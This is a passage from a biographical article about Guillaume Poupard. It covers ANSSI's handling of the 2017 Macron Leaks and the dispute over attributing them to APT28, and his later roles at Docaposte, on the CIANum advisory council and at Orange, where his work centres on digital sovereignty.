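In late summer 2016, after hackers had stolen and leaked emails from the Democratic Party in the United States, ANSSI and its parent secretariat warned the French parties of possible trouble in the 2017 presidential election. ANSSI held a workshop on 26 October, and every invited party except the National Front attended. The work was new to the agency and politically delicate, so it gave all sides the same technical advice and reported suspicious activity to the bodies that supervised the election.

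Much of what is public about the affair comes from *The Macron Leaks Operation*, a study published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and IRSEM, the French armed forces ministry's research institute. Macron's team had been receiving deceptive emails since December 2016. Some led to fake Microsoft login pages, at addresses such as "onedrive-en-marche.fr", where staff might enter their passwords. ANSSI visited the campaign's headquarters in early February to warn the staff, but the hackers still got into the accounts of at least five people close to Macron.

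Links to the stolen files appeared online on the evening of Friday 5 May, hours before the legal ban on campaigning began and two days before the final vote, which Macron won. Most of the material was authentic and dull, with some crude forgeries mixed in. American far-right accounts spread it first, then WikiLeaks spread it further.

The government called in ANSSI straight away. On 1 June, Poupard told the Associated Press that his investigators had found no trace of APT28 (Leicester, 2017, *France warns of risk of war in cyberspace*). He said the attack was "so generic and simple that it could have been practically ...", perhaps one person acting alone, but he did not rule out a state. He said he had nothing to show whether or not APT28 was responsible.

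Others were more willing to point at Russia, on different evidence:

| Who | Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro, April 2017 | APT28 sent the deceptive emails | Internet addresses and malware similar to those in earlier attacks |
| ThreatConnect, April 2017 | Consistent with APT28, unconfirmed | How the hackers had registered and hosted the false sites |
| Flashpoint, May 2017 | APT28, with moderate confidence | Several weak clues taken together |
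| The Insider, October 2017 | GRU officers | A name in the leaked spreadsheets that matched a man registered at a conference under a GRU unit |

None of this was conclusive. A hacker who wanted to frame Russia could have planted the name. In May 2017, the political scientist Thomas Rid put the likelihood of a Russian operation at about 60%.

Poupard's remarks changed too. In April he had said that the methods looked very similar to APT28's but that a "very competent group" might be imitating them. Five weeks later he described an attack that needed hardly any competence. He was probably referring first to the fake login sites that Trend Micro had found, and later to the traces ANSSI examined after the leak. "No trace of APT28" meant only that the agency could not identify the intruder, but newspaper readers could easily have taken it as clearing Russia.

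In *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025), dated 29 April, the French Foreign Ministry eventually blamed the GRU for sabotaging TV5Monde and for using APT28 in "attempts to destabilize the French elections in 2017". The ministry did not mention the Macron leak by name. Vincent Strubel, by then head of ANSSI, told an Assemblée nationale hearing that France had never before made such an official attribution on its own.

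### Should a state name its attackers?

Poupard's caution over the leak was part of his wider argument that a government could start a conflict by accusing the wrong country. Skilled attackers leave false trails, he said, and France had suffered attacks that "strangely resembled Chinese attacks" but came from elsewhere. His worst case was "a sort of permanent war" in which states, criminals and terrorists attacked one another without knowing who had done what. He wanted common rules for cyberspace, agreed worldwide rather than among two or three Western countries.

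On 9 May 2017 Admiral Michael Rogers, head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told senators that the agency had watched Russians penetrate French infrastructure and had warned the French. Poupard said the statement perplexed him. He had asked his contacts at the NSA why Rogers had made it, and they didn't really know either.

The TV5Monde attack is good evidence for Poupard's case, because anyone who believed the screens that night would have blamed jihadists. But it also shows the drawback of staying silent. France took ten years to officially name the GRU, and in the meantime, from 2021, APT28 targeted or compromised a dozen French organisations. It is impossible to know whether an earlier accusation would have deterred the group. The choice was never Poupard's alone, because accusing another state is a political decision for the government, even when technical evidence supports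 it.

### Defence and attack

Poupard's research at the DGA had served both attack and defence, but ANSSI only defends. Other parts of the state, including the armed forces, handle offensive operations. In December 2016, the defence minister announced a cyber command of 2,600 people for the armed forces. ANSSI joked about this distinction in its 2020 review, titling the chapter on its operations "La meilleure défense... c'est la défense !" ("The best defence is defence!").

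A company that has just lost its network has to let ANSSI's engineers look at everything. The separation makes it more willing to do so, because the engineers have no interest in keeping its weaknesses secret for use against someone else.

In November 2022, near the end of Poupard's term, the Senate committee examining ANSSI's funding heard him and the secretary general, Stéphane Bouillon, and then asked for an offensive component in the national cyberdefence strategy. It said this would help France defend itself better and deter attackers. Because the proposal concerned national strategy, the government could have adopted it without turning ANSSI into an attacking service.

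### Departure

Poupard announced on LinkedIn that he would leave at the end of 2022. Martin, in *Frances top cybersecurity official to leave post*, quoted him as feeling "happiness, pride, exhaustion" and a touch of nostalgia. He wrote that the job had brought "a few humiliations", which were useful reminders to stay humble, and joked in coarser terms that he had met some world-class unpleasant people.

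He also left a warning, writing that ANSSI's experts were "simply wonderful" and that it was in the whole country's interest "to preserve them from administrative stupidity" and give them what they needed to succeed over the long term. He did not say whom he blamed. Two years earlier he had praised the agency's administrative position, but the two views are compatible because he had admired ANSSI for being an exception, which is a reason to protect it.

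On 14 December, in his last weeks as head of ANSSI, Poupard answered questions from the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee in a public hearing (*Compte rendu n° 16*, 2022). The Council of Ministers appointed Strubel to succeed him on 4 January 2023, and Strubel took office the next day. Strubel had joined the DCSSI in 2005, spent about fifteen years there and at ANSSI, and then run OSIIC, the operator that had taken over the agency's secure communications. According to ANSSI, Strubel thanked Poupard for opening the agency up to the outside and making France a major player in European cybersecurity.

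## What has he done in companies since 2023?

Docaposte and then Orange hired Poupard to help sell the kind of trusted digital services he had called for as an official. He is also the unpaid co-chair of a government advisory council on AI and digital technology, where he has done his best-documented work since joining Orange.

### Expansion abroad at Docaposte

On 1 January 2023 Poupard became deputy chief executive of Docaposte and joined its executive committee. Docaposte put him in charge of its expansion abroad, starting with Europe. The company already operated in sixteen countries and wanted to become the leading provider of digital trust and security services in France and Europe by 2030. It expected stricter rules on data and infrastructure to create demand for its electronic signatures, archiving and cloud services. Poupard had spent years applying such rules, and he described the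 job as a continuation of his work for the state.

Docaposte had revenue of €750 million in 2021 and more than 6,500 staff. It held over 45 million medical records, which by its own account made it France's largest operator of health data.

Docaposte (2024) reported revenue of €954 million for 2023, Poupard's first year there. That was 27% more than in 2021, but he was still at ANSSI for half of that period. The company also did not separate French from foreign revenue, so it is hard to tell from the increase whether the expansion worked.

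### A cybersecurity package for small organisations

When Docaposte hired Poupard, its chief executive, Olivier Vallet, said he also valued Poupard's knowledge of cloud computing and cybersecurity. On 26 March 2024, at a security trade fair in Lille, the company launched a ready-made package for small and medium-sized firms, local authorities and hospitals. Poupard had told deputies in 2013 that small firms could not be expected to employ security specialists. The package let them sign one contract and call one help desk.

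Docaposte assembled it from the products of twelve partners:

| Need | Partners |
|---|---|
| Assessing the customer's security | Board of Cyber |
| Training staff with fake phishing emails | Arsen, Mailinblack |
| Secure backups | Oxibox |
| Detecting and blocking attacks | HarfangLab, Formind |
| Protecting email, browsing and web applications | Mailinblack, Olfeo, PSI, Ubika |
| Managing passwords | Wallix |
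| Insurance | CNP Assurances, Dattak |
| Responding to an attack | Formind |

The Campus Cyber agreed to offer the package to the first small firms that applied for its subsidised security assessments. Docaposte cited a survey it had run with Cyblex Consulting to show that customers needed the package. The survey found that one company in five had suffered a cyberattack and that 78% of very small firms spent less than €10,000 a year on security. It also found that nearly two-thirds could reach a higher level of security with good support, a finding in which Docaposte had a commercial interest because it was about to sell such support.

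Vallet spoke for Docaposte at the launch. Poupard promoted the package in a June brochure (Docaposte, 2024), writing that cybercrime now concerned everyone and that the company wanted to offer a simple, complete solution. His background makes it likely that he helped design the package, but the brochure only shows that he helped sell it. The company gave no sales target at the launch. It still advertises the package as the Cyber Pack, but that is weak evidence of how many customers bought it or became safer.

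### NumSpot and Docaposte's AI services

NumSpot is a French cloud provider for public bodies and companies that want control over their data. Docaposte owns it together with the public investor Banque des Territoires, the software company Dassault Systèmes and Bouygues Telecom (Caisse des Dépôts, 2026). NumSpot calls Docaposte the venture's leader on its partner page, *Docaposte*.

Since April 2025, NumSpot has offered managed services, in which it runs some of the underlying software for its customers. In December 2025, shortly before Poupard left Docaposte, NumSpot (2025) was still seeking SecNumCloud qualification for its most secure public cloud. It argued that its French governance and European infrastructure already put it beyond the reach of foreign laws.

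NumSpot obtained its SecNumCloud qualification after Poupard had left. The qualification, announced on 1 September 2026, covers the company's infrastructure offer, the basic computing capacity that customers rent to run their own software (NumSpot, 2026). This is the venture's most solid result because ANSSI made the decision, not the company or its owners.

Poupard ran ANSSI when it introduced SecNumCloud, and he then worked for Docaposte, the leading shareholder of NumSpot, which was applying for the qualification. It is unclear what he did for NumSpot. The shareholders chose Eric Haddad to head the company, and Vallet, not Poupard, welcomed him on their behalf in NumSpot's announcement.

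His part in Docaposte's AI business is just as hard to identify. *Docaposte*, a page about the company on the news site ActuIA, lists the creation of a data and AI division but does not connect it to Poupard. NumSpot added managed AI services in June 2026, four months after he started at Orange.

### Advising the government on digital sovereignty

Poupard was still at Docaposte when the government chose him to co-chair its new advisory council, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum), with Anne Bouverot. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced the council on 12 June 2025 at the VivaTech trade fair, according to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*.

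The council has seventeen members, including four parliamentarians. According to CIANum's *The AI and Digital Council*, the Prime Minister's appointees serve unpaid for two years and can serve a second term. The government may consult the council on draft laws but doesn't have to follow its advice. The council is under the minister's authority but makes its recommendations independently. CIANum's *Note d’intention* sets out its programme for 2025 to 2027, which covers the effects of AI on work, the protection of children online and the country's dependence on foreign technology.

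In 2026 Poupard and five others led the council's working group on digital sovereignty. They interviewed about thirty people from government, business, research and the open-source community. Their report, CIANum's *Souveraineté numérique*, is the fullest account of a position he has put his name to since leaving ANSSI. It is a collective text, so any given sentence may not be his.

The group estimated that France spends €150–180 billion a year on information technology. Software and cloud services account for roughly €50–70 billion of this, and France depends on foreign suppliers for 80–90% of them. Most of the money goes to American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The group worried about sudden price rises, worldwide outages and political pressure. It also pointed to American laws that apply abroad, such as the Cloud Act.

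Poupard and his colleagues called absolute sovereignty an illusion. They cited the state's audit office, the Cour des comptes, which considered it "costly and counter-productive". They wanted France to keep its freedom of choice, which requires several suppliers and the ability to leave any of them without losing data or paying a prohibitive price. Poupard had made much the same argument about weapons systems to deputies in 2013.

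French software companies and the state disagree about who should build the alternatives. Since 2024 the government has been introducing La Suite numérique, its own set of office software, and some French companies have accused it of taking over work that belongs to private business. Their complaint has some force, since as a customer the state could help them grow large enough to compete with Microsoft. But if the state only buys software, it may end up dependent on a French supplier instead of an American one. The working group thought the government had probably underestimated how hard it is to organise a market while also being one of its main users.

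It proposed a "Digital Commons Factory" that would identify the most important missing software and bring public and private developers together to write and maintain it. Digital commons are resources, such as open-source programs, that a community manages and others can reuse. A fund under Ariane, the new French authority for digital affairs and AI, would pay for strategic projects, and the state would also support them through its own purchasing. The group's principle for this spending was "public money, public code and public governance".

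Companies that depend on selling software licences have an obvious reason to dislike that principle. The group also acknowledged that open tools are still little used, partly because past failures have made public bodies and companies distrust each other. A new fund would address the shortage of money more easily than the distrust. CIANum's *Digital Sovereignty*, the English summary, also recommends that public purchasing favour projects by public-private consortia. Orange, Poupard's employer, could benefit from that because it sells cloud services to public bodies. The council listed his job title with his name, so readers can take this interest into account.

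### AI and attacks on town halls

Poupard made his clearest personal statement about AI earlier, in a magazine interview that La Poste Groupe published before the 2024 Paris Olympics. He said that AI multiplies attacks by automating them, and predicted that this and the attention the Games would bring to France would make attacks on local authorities more frequent.

The first reason is plausible, because a criminal who automates the work can target many more victims with little extra effort. But Poupard gave no figures, and he was speaking to his employer's magazine about a danger that Docaposte sold protection against. The interview ended with a mention of the new cybersecurity package.

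His practical advice did not require buying it. He told local authorities to train their staff to check who had sent an email and to use stronger passwords, and he referred them to the state's free guidance and to the regional response teams that ANSSI had helped set up. He also wanted elected officials, even those who were not experts, to ask how secure their systems were. He said a local authority "can be protected" by investing a little. This is reasonable encouragement to take basic precautions, which stop many common attacks, but it is too optimistic about a determined intruder.

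### Chief Trust Officer at Orange

TechAfrica News reported on 11 December 2025 that Orange had appointed Poupard chief trust officer (*Guillaume Poupard Named Orange Chief Trust Officer*, 2025). He sets the group's strategy and represents it in public. Orange also asked him to speed up development of cybersecurity products for consumers and businesses, and of trusted cloud and AI services. For this he works with Orange Business, the division that serves companies, and the Orange Cyberdefense division. Orange's announcement did not put him in charge of either.

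Orange was already pursuing sovereign technology before he arrived. TelecomTV's *Orange appoints sovereignty chief* reported that Orange Business had recently decided to move most of its IT systems to Bleu, a cloud company Orange owns with the consulting firm Capgemini. Orange and Deutsche Telekom had also formed a European alliance on sovereign technology with ten other companies. Deutsche Telekom's business-services division, T-Systems, had appointed its own chief sovereignty officer, Christine Knackfuß-Nikolic, in September 2025.

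On 19 February 2026, less than three weeks after Poupard started, Orange (2026) presented a five-year plan called "Trust the future", which treats trust as a competitive advantage. He may have contributed after his appointment in December, but a plan of this size was probably well advanced by then.

Orange's chief executive, Christel Heydemann, described the problem Poupard faces when she told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 16 April that the company itself depended on American software and cloud suppliers, including Oracle, Microsoft and Broadcom. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 28* (2026), she said Orange negotiated hard over renewals and had exit plans for some of these products. She also said that 30% of Orange's international network functions should be open source or developed in-house by 2028, up from 20%.

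Heydemann argued that sovereignty begins with physical networks, because a French cloud still needs fibre and submarine cables that someone else might control. Orange owns many of these, but the chips in its home internet boxes all come from Taiwanese factories. She also criticised a draft European cybersecurity law that would restrict the choice of network equipment suppliers, saying it could replace one dependence with another on even fewer companies. Orange has a financial interest in this argument because it would have to pay to replace equipment, but the risk is real if only one or two suppliers remain.

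By June 2026 Orange was using the word "sovereign" for products whose technology came from quite different places. Blackman (2026), in *Sovereignty is the word*, described two of them. Live Collaboration offers email, video calls and document editing on software from an entirely European supply chain, and runs in a Grenoble data centre with the SecNumCloud qualification. Live Intelligence, an AI platform, uses open-source tools from the American company LangChain, although Orange hosts and manages the platform. Rouen's university hospital has chosen Live Intelligence for its 15,000 health workers and hopes it will cut the time its researchers need for a grant application from three weeks to two days.

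Blackman concluded that European telecoms companies' "sovereign" clouds mostly rely on American technology, and that the companies offer control over its use more than independence from it. He quoted several Orange executives on these products but did not mention Poupard.

Whether such control is enough depends on the danger. A French operator with a French data centre can protect a hospital's records from an American court order. But if the operator licenses its software from an American company, that company can still raise the price or stop updates. Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software, has this weakness. Open-source tools such as LangChain's are safer in this respect, because Orange could keep using and modifying the code it already has.
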